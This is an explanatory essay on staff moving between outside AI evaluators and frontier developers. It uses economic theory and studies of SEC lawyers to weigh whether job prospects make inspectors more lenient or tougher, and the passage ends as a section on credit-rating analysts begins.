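# The revolving door between AI evaluators and frontier developers

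## How a future job can change an inspector's judgement

The revolving door is the movement of staff between bodies that inspect or regulate companies and the companies themselves. People mostly use the phrase about government, typically for an official who leaves an agency to join a firm it oversees. Staff also move between audit firms and their clients, and between credit-rating agencies and banks. They now also move between frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and the outside evaluators who test those models.

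An inspector who might one day work for the company they inspect has a reason to please it, but also a reason to impress it, which can mean finding faults that its own staff missed. Economists and lawyers have debated for decades which motive is stronger, mostly for utility regulators and securities lawyers, and only recently for AI evaluators.

### Who tests frontier models, and what they decide

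An evaluator is an outside organisation, or a person working for one, that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Some evaluators are government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are private, such as Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR. Twelve research organisations make up the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent testing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a sharply critical account of the Forum, describes staff moving freely between the AI companies, the charities that fund safety work and the evaluators.

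Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, the version the developer was about to release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Developers have begun to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz judged the terms weaker than its chief executive's earlier pledge in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*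 (2026).

However much access evaluators have, they make many choices that no rule settles. An evaluator with a few weeks to test a new model has to pick which dangers to look for and how hard to push. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of turning up in fifty tries and a better than 99 per cent chance in five thousand, so stopping early can change the result. The evaluator also has to choose how to word the findings, since "no evidence of sabotage" and "too little testing to rule out sabotage" can describe the same data. Where the developer may black out confidential passages before publication, somebody has to decide which redactions to fight.

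Two honest evaluators could make all of these choices differently, so a slight bias toward the developer would be very hard to detect from outside. The evaluator might not notice it either.

Frontier developers are the obvious next employers for AI evaluators because they run internal teams that do nearly the same work, and there are only a few such developers. Having so few likely employers is unusual. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, traced the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies. Of the 495 who had come from the public sector, only 128 had gone to a firm in the sector their old agency covered. Admittedly, these are senior people, and someone like a retired general is useful to more kinds of company than a specialist in getting language models to misbehave.

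The pay gap is harder to establish. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tells a story about two rag dolls in which a developer offers an evaluator four times his salary during the evaluation, but the multiple is part of the fiction. The evaluator also fears that a harsh report will mean no invitation to evaluate the next model. That fear is about access, and would remain even if no evaluator ever changed jobs.

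### Going easy or showing skill

The rent-seeking hypothesis is that inspectors go easy on companies to win favour with future employers. An inspector who ends up serving the company's interests instead of the public's is said to be captured. Brezis and Weiss (1997) treated the later job as an implicit bribe. Where open bribes are too dangerous, a firm can offer a post that pays more than the regulator could earn elsewhere, and it has reason to do so whenever the profit from lax regulation exceeds the cost of capturing the regulator. The regulator's present salary doesn't prevent this, because the regulator receives it whatever they decide.

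Officials sometimes explicitly trade leniency for a future job. Eckstein and colleagues recount the case of Darleen Druyun, a US Air Force procurement official who received a nine-month prison sentence for approving a Boeing contract at inflated prices in return for better prospects of a job there. Most inspectors will never be involved in anything like this. If a company only hints at a job, an inspector can't enforce the promise. The company could accept the lenient report and hire someone else, so it is unclear why an inspector would rely on the hint.

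The answer that De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, give is that hiring is public. In their model a long-lived firm faces a series of experts, each of whom serves for one period. The firm wants to sell a product that would earn it a gain G. With probability q the product is unsafe and would do damage D to other people. The expert may find proof of the danger, and can sometimes hide that proof but can never fabricate it. The model also assumes that

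D > G > qD.

A policymaker who knew of the danger should stop the product, because D exceeds G. If the policymaker hears nothing, the product should go ahead, because G exceeds qD, so an expert's silence amounts to approval. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm's gain G is 10, the damage D is 50 and the probability of danger q is 0.1. The expected damage is then 5, which is less than 10, so a product with no evidence against it goes to market. An expert who buries proof of danger gives the firm 10 and does 50 in damage to everyone else.

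Unlike a bribe, which has to stay secret, a job is visible to later experts. When the firm hires an expert who reported no danger, the next expert can see that reporting no danger is rewarded, and the two sides never need to discuss it. This works only if the firm deals with inspectors repeatedly and is patient enough to care about its reputation for rewarding them. In a one-off encounter, the promise of a job is not credible, and De Chiara and Schwarz would allow inspectors to go on to work for the firm. Frontier developers release one model after another and deal with a small pool of evaluators, which looks much more like the repeated case.

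They prefer to forbid the move only for experts who reported no evidence of danger. That removes the reward for silence and keeps some of the benefits of allowing moves, since expertise still reaches industry and agencies can recruit at lower pay because recruits expect to earn more later. But it would be unfair to an evaluator who tested a safe model and truthfully reported no danger.

The human-capital hypothesis is that inspectors work harder or act tougher because employers pay for expertise built on the job. It assumes as much self-interest as the rival hypothesis, but the two differ on what employers want from the inspectors they hire. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) explains this difference, then tests both hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If an employer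 wants technical knowledge, inspectors have a reason to inspect well, because that is how they acquire it. They have a reason to network and go easy if the employer wants a friend in the agency or is repaying a favour.

One way the human-capital hypothesis works is through signalling, which means acting in a way that shows ability to employers who cannot observe it directly. Zheng makes this condition explicit in *The revolving door*. If an employer could measure an inspector's skill perfectly, an aggressive case would add nothing to the inspector's application. The condition may not fully hold in AI testing. Evaluators can publish code and papers, and a developer whose staff have worked beside an evaluator for months has a fair idea how good that person is, even without a harsh report.

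Zheng introduces another incentive, called "market-expansion", under which officials widen or complicate the rules because they will later sell help in dealing with them. An evaluator who pressed for compulsory testing and then founded a testing company would fit this pattern.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes how wanting to avoid criticism can make a regulator lenient. A utility regulator may be unsure whether a company's costs are high or low. The company will complain and expose the mistake if the regulator sets the price too low, but will keep quiet if the price is too high. Even an otherwise public-spirited regulator who wants to avoid criticism will therefore tend to set the price too high. Leaver found that data on American state utility commissions fitted this explanation, and rejected the capture hypothesis. The same problem could arise in AI evaluation,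 because a developer knows its model better than any outsider does and has reason to rebut a false alarm but not a false all-clear. An evaluator could become lenient in this way without wanting a job at any particular developer.

### What Che and Salant modelled

For the theory behind the human-capital hypothesis, deHaan and colleagues cite two quite different papers from the same 1995 issue of the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

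Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, studies how the prospect of an industry job and possible collusion between regulator and firm affect the regulator's effort in office. Che finds that both may benefit the government, although they appear harmful.

A regulator can spend time building technical knowledge or connections with other officials. If firms hire for knowledge, studying to get a later job also makes the regulator better at the current one. For example, an AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer, and so learns as much as possible about how developers train their models, becomes better at spotting what went wrong in training.

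The signalling version instead assumes that the work teaches nothing an employer values. Employers want able people but cannot tell who they are, so they look at enforcement results, and regulators become more aggressive to have good results to show. The most able regulators then leave. The government loses them, but it still gains from letting regulators take these jobs, because everyone works harder while hoping to be hired.

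De Chiara and Schwarz find that allowing collusion may prompt monitoring effort. A regulator can only make a deal to hide a fault after finding it, so the chance of a deal is a reason to look. A government that prevented every such deal would remove that reason and might get less monitoring, which is why the paper's title refers to an optimal tolerance. However, the public will never learn about some of the faults that the extra monitoring finds.

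De Chiara and Schwarz point out that the regulator and the firm in Che's model meet only once. The firm therefore cannot build a reputation for hiring lenient inspectors, and that reputation is what makes capture work in their own later model. It is therefore unclear how far Che's optimism applies to an industry in which the same few companies do the hiring year after year.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studies investment by public utilities. A power station costs a great deal up front, and once it is built, the regulator can cut prices and the company cannot undo the investment. Managers who foresee this will not build. Repeated dealings can help, because managers can keep investing for as long as regulators let them earn a return. But if the manager and the regulator both leave office on the same known date, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last period, so neither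 has a reason to cooperate in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

Salant models this as a repeated game in which each player can respond to what happened earlier. When managers and regulators serve finite terms that coincide, the incentive to invest is minimal. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the firm's performance. The intuition is that a regulator who expects to work for the company still has something to lose at the end of their term.

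deHaan and colleagues credit Salant with the suggestion that SEC staff might enforce aggressively "to signal their competence to their prospective employers". That is a poor match. Salant's abstract contains no hidden ability, no employer trying to guess at it and no extra toughness, and De Chiara and Schwarz describe the paper as one about cooperation between managers and regulators that leads to higher investment. The signalling argument belongs to Che, whom deHaan and colleagues also cite for it, so their hypothesis survives with one theoretical parent where the citations suggest two. If anything, Salant's mechanism seems to run toward accommodation: the regulator's stake in the company is what makes it safe for the company to invest. That may be good for people who need electricity. It gives no reason to expect harsher inspections from would-be employees.

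### A formula for the sign of the effect

The tug between pleasing and impressing fits in one line. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Value of toughness = (skill noticed − resentment caused) × pay gain

"Skill noticed" is how much a tough finding raises the evaluator's chance of a job offer by showing ability. "Resentment caused" is how much the finding lowers that chance by annoying someone with a say in hiring. The pay gain is the yearly salary at the developer minus the evaluator's current one. When the bracket is positive, the evaluator behaves as the human-capital hypothesis predicts, and when it is negative, the result is rent-seeking.

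Suppose an evaluator who could earn $200,000 more by joining a frontier developer finds a serious flaw in one developer's model. That developer reads the full report regardless of what is published. Its staff notice the evaluator's skill, but some of them resent the finding. Other developers see only what the evaluator publishes, and they don't resent it because the model isn't theirs.

| | Findings public | Findings redacted |
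|---|---|---|
| Skill noticed by the tested developer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Skill noticed by other developers | 0.12 | 0 |
| Resentment caused | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Change in the chance of an offer | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Multiplied by $200,000 | +$20,000 | −$4,000 |

The two columns have the same evaluator, flaw and salary but opposite signs, because redaction removed the audience that would have admired the work and left the one that minded it. The pay gain magnifies the value in the bracket but cannot change its sign, so very high salaries at developers do not by themselves support either hypothesis.

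This reversal depends on the assumptions, though. A published flaw probably embarrasses the developer more than a redacted one. If the developer's resentment after publication were 0.18 instead of 0.07, toughness would cost the evaluator $2,000 in that case too. Other developers might also dislike a tough evaluator because they expect the same treatment. If they credited the evaluator with 0.12 for skill but subtracted 0.16 for toughness, and the tested developer's figures stayed as in the table, toughness would cost the evaluator $12,000 with publication and $4,000 with redaction.

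Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* shows formally that, in procurement, a supervisor's career concerns may make collusion worse. When they do, the supervisor's current employer does better to withhold part of the supervisor's record from the future employer. So publishing evaluators' findings in full would help if the people reading them value skill, but could backfire if they value docility.

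The formula also treats toughness as good, though it may not be. An employer who hires based on published findings may notice a dramatic demonstration sooner than a careful measurement of something dull. An evaluator trying to impress that employer would be harsher without being more accurate, and the public needs accuracy. The formula also leaves out conscience and the desire for the respect of colleagues, who may think poorly of a lenient report.

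### Incentive, selection and later influence

Suppose evaluators who later joined developers had written harsher reports than evaluators who stayed. One explanation is that they were trying to impress potential employers, which would be an incentive effect because the prospect of a job changed their work.

But selection can produce the same pattern even when no evaluator changes their behaviour. Suppose five of ten evaluators find eight faults in every model they test and the other five find four, regardless of their job prospects. If developers hire four of the more thorough five, those who leave average eight faults and the six who stay average about 4.7, so a comparison makes it look as if the revolving door encourages rigour. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If developers prefer evaluators whose outlook they like, those who leave look captured even though none of them went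 easy on a developer.

deHaan and colleagues argue that for policy the difference between ability and effort is not necessarily relevant, since in either case the agency gets aggressive work out of people who later leave. That seems right about work already done. It is less helpful for anyone thinking of closing the door. If the prospect of a job was driving the effort, a ban would make inspectors ease off. If selection explained everything, the inspectors already in post would carry on exactly as before, though the agency might find it harder to recruit good ones.

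After leaving office, former officials can use their knowledge and friendships to get gentler treatment from their old colleagues, which Eckstein and colleagues distinguish from favours done in advance. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms win more procurement contracts after appointing recent ex-regulators. Firms could gain in this way even if the officials had been incorruptible in office. A former AI evaluator working for a developer would know which tests the old team runs and which it tends to skip, and friends on that team might accept the former evaluator's claims without checking them.

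Timing is the best way to distinguish incentive, selection and later influence. An incentive should change a person's work as a job becomes a prospect, and the change should be stronger toward the likely employer than toward other companies. Selection should appear as a steady difference from the first day. Later influence should appear only after the move, in the work of the people who stayed. Comparing leavers with stayers, averaged over whole careers, cannot separate incentive from selection. Comparing finished reports cannot detect leniency in the choice of what to examine. In their own data, deHaan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because the SEC does not name the targets it investigated but never charged. The gap could be large for AI evaluators, who choose which dangers to test for.

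Two remedies address different parts of this problem, though neither is aimed at selection. A look-back review re-examines a person's past judgements after that person joins a company they judged. It can catch favours done before leaving but doesn't affect what the person does afterwards. A cooling-off period bars a former inspector from taking certain jobs or contacting the old office for a fixed time. It can weaken both the incentive and the later influence.

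### Moves from developers to evaluators

Staff also move from developers to evaluators. The formula does not apply to them, because they have already given up the developer's salary. Eckstein and colleagues describe how experience in an industry may leave officials unduly sympathetic to its interests, especially to the people they used to work with. A former employee of a developer may find its safety arguments reasonable partly because they are familiar, and may be reluctant to write that an old friend's team was careless. An evaluator who left the developer on bad terms could have the opposite bias.

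A related effect, cultural capture, can happen without a job move. Inspectors who spend their days among the people they inspect can come to share the industry's attitudes without noticing, because they befriend those people or identify with them. This can also happen to an embedded evaluator who has never worked for a developer.

deHaan and colleagues gathered little evidence on arrivals, but it is reassuring, since SEC lawyers who came from private law firms showed no systematic difference in case outcomes. Evaluators who come from a developer also know how it works when no outsider is looking, which is hard to learn any other way. In a conflict-of-interest policy quoted by Bak-Coleman, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". That question applies equally to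 past and future employers, and some evaluators will have both, since a person who came from a developer can also go back.

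## Securities lawyers who left for defence law firms

The rent-seeking hypothesis predicts that inspectors go easy on future employers, so those who later change sides should have a record of weak cases. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested this using 336 SEC trial lawyers and 284 civil cases of false accounting that the agency brought between 1990 and 2007. Overall, it found the opposite. The finding is narrower than people sometimes suggest, and it depends heavily on who hired the lawyers.

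### How to recognise a tough lawyer

In July 2011, when data collection ended, 196 of the 336 lawyers (58%) still worked at the SEC, 37 (11%) had left for employers other than law firms, and 103 (31%) had joined private law firms. deHaan and colleagues call these 103 lawyers "revolvers", a term that more generally means inspectors who later take a job on the inspected side.

The study was possible because court dockets name the SEC's lawyers. In 1998, for example, the SEC charged eight people at a Missouri trucking company with inventing customer orders. The docket lists four SEC lawyers, and a legal directory shows that one of them later became a partner at Latham & Watkins, a large law firm. deHaan and colleagues traced every lawyer this way, then counted how often each new employer appeared in their sample as a defence firm. Latham & Watkins appeared six times, so that lawyer got a specialisation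 score of six. Lawyers who stayed at the SEC, or who joined a firm that never appeared, scored zero.

Winning isn't much use as a measure of toughness. About 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, and a settlement can mean that either side gave in. deHaan and colleagues used three other outcomes:

- the damages the SEC collected (the median was $84,000 and the mean about $5.8 million, with nothing at all in a quarter of observations);
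- whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, which the SEC can prompt by referring the matter to the Department of Justice (45%);
- whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally (54%).

Charging the chief executive counts as tough because someone who may lose the right to run a public company will fight hard. It also risks angering an influential person, which matters to a lawyer who wants a job in the private sector.

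Damages are the least reliable measure of how hard the SEC's lawyers tried. The SEC may decline to seek them because innocent shareholders would end up paying, or because there is no money to collect. In the trucking case, it sought no civil penalties from the defendants who settled, since they had shown they couldn't pay.

Each of the 666 observations is one lawyer on one case. To compare lawyers who worked on equally serious cases, the regressions control for the company's size, the fall in its share price when the misconduct came out, how long the misconduct lasted, press coverage, the number of SEC lawyers on the case, and each lawyer's education and experience.

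### The result depends on the hiring firm

As a group, revolvers hardly differed from the other lawyers. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were somewhat more common in their cases, but neither difference was statistically significant once deHaan and colleagues added the controls. With the controls, damages differed among cases that had some damages, but not when cases with none were included.

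The results changed when the researchers considered which firm each lawyer had joined. Lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had tougher records on all three measures.

| | Revolvers against others, raw | Revolvers against others, with controls | Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialisation, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | No clear difference | Higher, where there were any | 28% higher, where there were any |
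| Criminal case | 51% against 42% | No clear difference | 6.8% more likely |
| Chief executive charged | 60% against 52% | No clear difference | 7.4% more likely |

These effect sizes come from the September 2014 manuscript. The published abstract gives the same sample, overall conclusion and exceptions, but no effect sizes. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), an article about the SEC's leadership, reports that the study found revolvers as a group were tougher on criminal cases and chief executives but no different on money. This matches the manuscript's raw comparison but contradicts its regressions.

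The 28% needs some care too. Among the revolvers' cases, the median new employer had appeared once as a defence firm and the employer at the 75th percentile had appeared twice, so the step in question is from one case to two. The regression coefficient is 0.279, which gives 28% if you read it as the effect of one extra case. But deHaan and colleagues took the logarithm of the count before running the regression. If they first added one to every count, as researchers usually do when many counts are zero, the step from one case to two multiplies damages by

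(3 ÷ 2)^0.279 ≈ 1.12

which is an increase of about 12%. The direction is the same, but the effect is less than half the size. The 6.8% and 7.4% are marginal effects from a model of probabilities, so they are presumably percentage points. That would take the chance of charging a chief executive from 54% to about 61%.

The data behind the specialist result are also thin. Only 59 of the 666 observations involve a lawyer who joined a firm with at least two defences in the sample, and only 33 involve a firm with at least four. In those 33, the SEC charged the chief executive 82% of the time, against 52% for lawyers who were not revolvers. The gap is large, but several of the observations may come from the same case. With the full set of controls, the result for chief executives is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The damages result also disappears in two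 of the robustness tests, one of which ranks the hiring firms by prestige instead of by how often they faced the SEC.

The rent-seeking hypothesis still does not fit these cases. If defence firms rewarded lawyers for going easy on defendants in court, the lawyers they hired should have had weaker records than their colleagues, but in this sample they did not.

### Able lawyers or ambitious ones

deHaan and colleagues conclude that job prospects made SEC lawyers try harder. Selection could produce the same numbers, if the firms that know most about SEC litigation simply hired the better lawyers.

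Decent evidence suggests that the SEC loses its stronger lawyers. Cox and Thomas report that Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard followed everyone who worked in the SEC's Enforcement Division in 2004 and found that only 48% were still at the agency in June 2016. Lawyers who had worked on more complex cases were more likely to have left, and long-serving lawyers tended to underperform the rest. Choi and Pritchard interpret this as meritocracy rather than capture. You would also expect this pattern if the prospect of a job had no effect on anybody's effort.

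deHaan and colleagues tried to separate ability from effort by estimating how likely each lawyer was to leave. They used the lawyer's law school, experience, office, cases and past results. Graduates of elite law schools were more likely to go, and so were lawyers in Washington. A lawyer's enforcement record made no detectable difference. They also labelled 14% of the lawyers "stars" and 10% "lemons" according to their results, and neither label predicted leaving. They then added each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving to the main regressions, and the link between specialist firms and tough outcomes survived.

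That test probably detects only part of the problem, because an estimate based on law schools and case histories misses talent that shows up in neither. The estimate also covers departures to any employer, although the problem depends on whom the specialist firms choose to hire.

deHaan and colleagues have another argument. If ability explained everything, they reason, all the good lawyers who left should have tough records, yet only those who joined specialists did. But specialist firms are the employers with most use for a talented SEC litigator and the best placed to recognise one. If they hired the best litigators and other firms took the rest, the data would look the same.

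Comparing each lawyer's cases over time would be more informative, but the sample is too small. About 60% of the revolvers appear in only one case, and just 15 have cases both in their last year at the SEC and before it. Those 15 show no reliable change. Across the larger sample, cases that finished within a year of a revolver's departure were less likely to include a charge against the chief executive, but damages and criminal cases did not differ.

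That drop could be a favour to a new employer. deHaan and colleagues point out that the human-capital hypothesis also predicts it, since a lawyer who already has an offer, or whose reputation rests on earlier cases, has little left to prove. The study therefore shows that tough records and specialist jobs are correlated, but not that the prospect of those jobs made lawyers tougher.

### Washington, and firms full of former colleagues

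Two results point towards rent-seeking. One concerns lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, who made up about 35% of the sample. They work close to the agency's senior officials, so a law firm might value their contacts more than their courtroom skill. Outside Washington, lawyers who later joined specialist firms had more criminal cases (the coefficient for specialisation is 0.888). The adjustment for Washington is −0.929, which leaves almost no link there.

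deHaan and colleagues call this partial support for rent-seeking. It is fairly weak support, because the Washington lawyers who joined specialists come out as no softer than their colleagues on criminal cases. They merely lack the extra toughness found elsewhere. Damages and charges against chief executives show no such Washington effect.

The result for defence firms is more worrying. The SEC collected lower damages when the defending firms had hired more former SEC lawyers, though criminal cases and charges against chief executives did not differ. The former SEC lawyers may have influenced their old colleagues, but a more innocent explanation is that firms with many of these lawyers are good at keeping damages down. A separate regression found no link between the defence firms' prestige and the outcomes, which counts a little against the innocent explanation, but prestige is a crude measure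 of skill in this kind of case.

Several other comparisons showed no sign of favouritism. Lawyers were no softer on companies in their own city, where they were most likely to look for work. Those who later left for specialist firms were, if anything, more likely to have criminal cases against local companies. Younger lawyers, who had more of their careers ahead of them, did not differ from older ones.

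### Cases that never reached a court

The study's most important limit is that its sample consists mostly of trial lawyers, who usually take over only after SEC investigators have looked into a company and the agency has decided to bring charges. The data would therefore not show a favour done during the investigation.

deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect check. When a scandal gets heavy press coverage, the SEC can hardly decline to act, so a lawyer who wanted to help the company would have to do it during the case. Revolvers' results in these high-profile cases were no softer than in others. That's a sensible test, but it covers the cases in which quietly dropping the matter is hardest, and the concern is about obscure ones.

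The study also leaves out administrative proceedings, which go before the agency's own judges and do not name the SEC's lawyers. deHaan and colleagues understand these proceedings to carry milder sanctions, so steering a case towards them could itself be a favour. Cox and Thomas describe work by Stavros Gadinis on SEC actions against brokers and investment banks in 2007 and 2008. Defendants from big firms were more likely than those from small firms to get an administrative proceeding instead of a court case, and less likely to face charges as individuals. Gadinis did not check whether former SEC lawyers had represented the defendants, so the revolving door is only one possible cause.

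Two members of the deHaan team later found a similar pattern for accountants. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) found that between 1996 and 2009 the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the largest audit firms, even after controlling for the severity of the violation. This doesn't test the revolving door either, but it suggests that an agency can be lenient in choosing whom to charge even if it is tough on the defendants it does charge.

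The accounting journal that published the deHaan study printed a critical discussion alongside it. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, questioned how the study measured both the revolving-door incentive and the quality of oversight, and judged that "its limitations are too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". The study does have a measurement problem, because it infers a lawyer's incentives from the job the lawyer eventually took. Someone who spent years seeking a defence job and never got one counts as having had no such incentive. Still, Hayes's verdict seems too harsh, because the study gives useful evidence against one specific claim, that defence firms hire the lawyers who went easy in court.

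Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, accepted the study's findings but said that former and current SEC employees had been in contact long before cases reached litigation. He was quoted in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, an article about an early version of the study. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former employees helping companies to influence SEC rules, fend off investigations and win exemptions from federal law. From 2001 to 2010, more than 400 former employees filed almost 2,000 forms disclosing that they planned to represent someone before the agency. They have to file only for the first two years after leaving, so the forms undercount how often former employees did this work.

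Counts like these show that former SEC staff had contact with the agency, but not that it favoured them. POGO also found that former SEC staff had requested most of the waivers that the agency granted to one class of large companies between 2006 and 2012. But specialists handle most such requests, and many of them used to work at the SEC, so the figure is little evidence of favouritism without the success rate of other lawyers' requests.

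The case of Robert Allen Stanford, who ran a large Ponzi scheme, shows more concretely what court records can miss. *The Non-Revolving Door* (Platt, 2021) cites a report by the SEC's inspector general on the agency's failure to pursue him. The former head of enforcement in the SEC's Fort Worth office had played a significant part in several decisions to quash investigations of Stanford. After leaving, he sought to represent Stanford three times, and briefly did so in 2006 before the SEC's ethics office told him it was improper. This sequence doesn't prove that he helped quash the investigations in the hope of work, but if he did, no study of cases that reached court could have detected it.

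Later research has looked at the SEC's more routine work. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the SEC's reviews of company filings, which the law requires at least once every three years for each public company. Staff send the company comments on what it should improve, and the company can negotiate. Far more companies go through these reviews than face a court case, and few outsiders pay attention to them.

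Research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee, summarized by the University of Texas's McCombs business school in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, links indirect revolving-door connections to weaker SEC reviews. Kubic suggests that a cooling-off period longer than one year could improve the reviews. Toynbee cautions that the SEC has limited staff and that people from industry know where the risks are, so keeping them away from certain companies has a drawback.

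Platt also reports a study by Pamela Ban and Hye Young You of nearly 3,000 organisations that lobbied the SEC over new financial rules between 2009 and 2014. The SEC was more likely to respond to suggestions from organisations that employed at least one former SEC employee, though these organisations may also write better suggestions. Even so, the evidence for rent-seeking looks stronger in rule-making and filing reviews than in court, where a judge, an opponent and often the press are watching.

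### The people who set the agenda

Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers as evidence that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, which covers his move to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, reports this and responds that that kind of analysis may miss subtle effects. If Khuzami meant the study by deHaan and colleagues, its results are not evidence about people in his position, because it covered trial lawyers and explicitly excluded senior leadership.

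Cox and Thomas think the risk lies with senior officials. Several layers of supervisors review the work of ordinary SEC staff, so a junior lawyer has little room to do a favour, whereas the heads of the SEC's divisions decide which kinds of misconduct to pursue. Cox and Thomas traced the careers of these division heads and of the agency's general counsels back to 1934, and counted how many had come from the private sector within the previous eighteen months. The number rose from 2 out of 14 between 1934 and 1954 to 23 out of 31, or 74%, between 1997 and 2017.

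These officials joined the agency from outside, so the worry is less that they will favour a future employer than that they will see the world as their former clients do. Cox and Thomas found no measurable evidence that such hires had biased the agency towards industry, and were cautiously optimistic about the expertise they brought. They suggest pairing a division head from outside with a deputy who rose through the agency.

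Hiring from industry also has a more mundane drawback. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC from 2013, came from a law firm with many financial clients, and her husband worked at another law firm. In her first two years or so, conflicts of interest forced her to recuse herself (step aside) from more than four dozen enforcement investigations. Her recusals sometimes delayed settlements, and in at least one case may have led to a lighter punishment.

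The argument about supervision is also a problem for the human-capital hypothesis. If supervisors leave trial lawyers little room to weaken a case, they presumably leave them little room to toughen one. The tough outcomes that deHaan and colleagues found might then reflect which lawyers got the serious cases, and specialist firms might have wanted lawyers with that experience. deHaan and colleagues control for severity as well as they can but have to assume that trial lawyers influence the outcome.

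### Why a defence firm might want a tough lawyer

SEC lawyers could also join plaintiffs' firms, which sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Platt shows that the work is similar, often under the same legal rule, and that about a fifth of settled shareholder class actions concern the same company and misconduct as an SEC case. Platt estimates that revenue per lawyer at one elite plaintiffs' firm compares very well with that at leading defence firms. A lawyer who enjoyed holding companies to account could therefore keep doing so and be well paid.

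SEC lawyers almost never leave to do traditional plaintiffs' work. Platt found no one with recent SEC experience doing it at any of the ten leading plaintiffs' firms, and none of the SEC enforcement lawyers he identified from 2015 had left to do it. Of the enforcement division's upper and middle managers in January 2020, 85% had worked for defence firms and none for plaintiffs' firms.

If employers were paying for general skill in securities litigation, plaintiffs' firms should want these lawyers too. Platt therefore suggests that the pattern may support the critics, because employers may be paying for SEC lawyers' connections inside the agency, which are useless to a firm that sues companies directly. Another possibility is cultural capture, in which SEC lawyers have absorbed the defence bar's low opinion of shareholder lawsuits.

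A third reading is more favourable to the human-capital hypothesis. Knowing how the SEC chooses its cases, what evidence persuades it and when it will settle is expertise, but it is mainly valuable to someone who has to deal with the SEC. Platt found a steady flow of SEC lawyers to firms that represent whistleblowers, who bring their evidence to the agency. Those firms want the SEC to act, so they have no use for a lawyer who can persuade it to be lenient. They could use either inside knowledge or contacts, though, and the career data do not show which of the two they hire for.

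Defence firms are unusual employers for a former inspector because they sell protection against the SEC, and so get more business when people fear the SEC. When the agency charges a chief executive personally, the executive often hires a separate law firm, and deHaan and colleagues found more defence firms in cases with such a charge. Charging the chief executive, which is one of their three measures of toughness, therefore creates work for the industry that later hires the SEC's lawyers.

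Other evidence fits this. Platt cites Zheng's observation that a boom in foreign-bribery enforcement benefited the former officials who had moved to firms defending against it. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that when an agency tightens its rules for companies, those companies appoint more former regulators. A one-standard-deviation increase in regulation was associated with 10.3% to 28.9% more such appointments, relative to the average.

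SEC lawyers are unlikely to be tough in order to create this demand, because one lawyer's cases barely change the size of the market and rival firms share any benefit. More importantly, the hiring firm has no reason to resent the toughness. A tough case cost some other firm's client money and showed that the lawyer is good. A commentator in JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think* compares the hiring firm to a basketball team that wants the opponent who knocked it out of the playoffs. The comparison understates the point, because even a firm that opposed the lawyer was paid when its client lost.

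In the formula for the value of toughness, "resentment caused" is therefore close to zero for a defence firm, which makes the human-capital hypothesis easy to support. It would be much harder to support if the accused company did the hiring, but deHaan and colleagues do not test that case. They put the 37 lawyers who left for employers other than law firms in the comparison group with those who stayed. Counting these lawyers as revolvers changes the results little, but the study does not show whether any of them joined a company they had charged. No lawyer in the sample joined a law firm they had opposed in court, and deHaan and colleagues suspect that lawyers avoid such moves because they would look bad.

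These data don't include the kind of move an AI evaluator makes by joining the developer whose model they tested. A harsh report embarrasses the developer, which earns nothing from stricter testing. A consultancy that helps developers pass outside evaluations would be a closer match to a defence firm.

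## Credit-rating analysts hired by the firms and banks they rated

Some credit-rating analysts go to work for a company they rated. The SEC study did not test this kind of move. An analyst judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt and proposes a grade. Moody's grades run from Aaa, for the safest debt, down to C. Usually the borrower approaches the agency and pays for the rating, which *Credit Ratings* (2024) calls the issuer-pays model.

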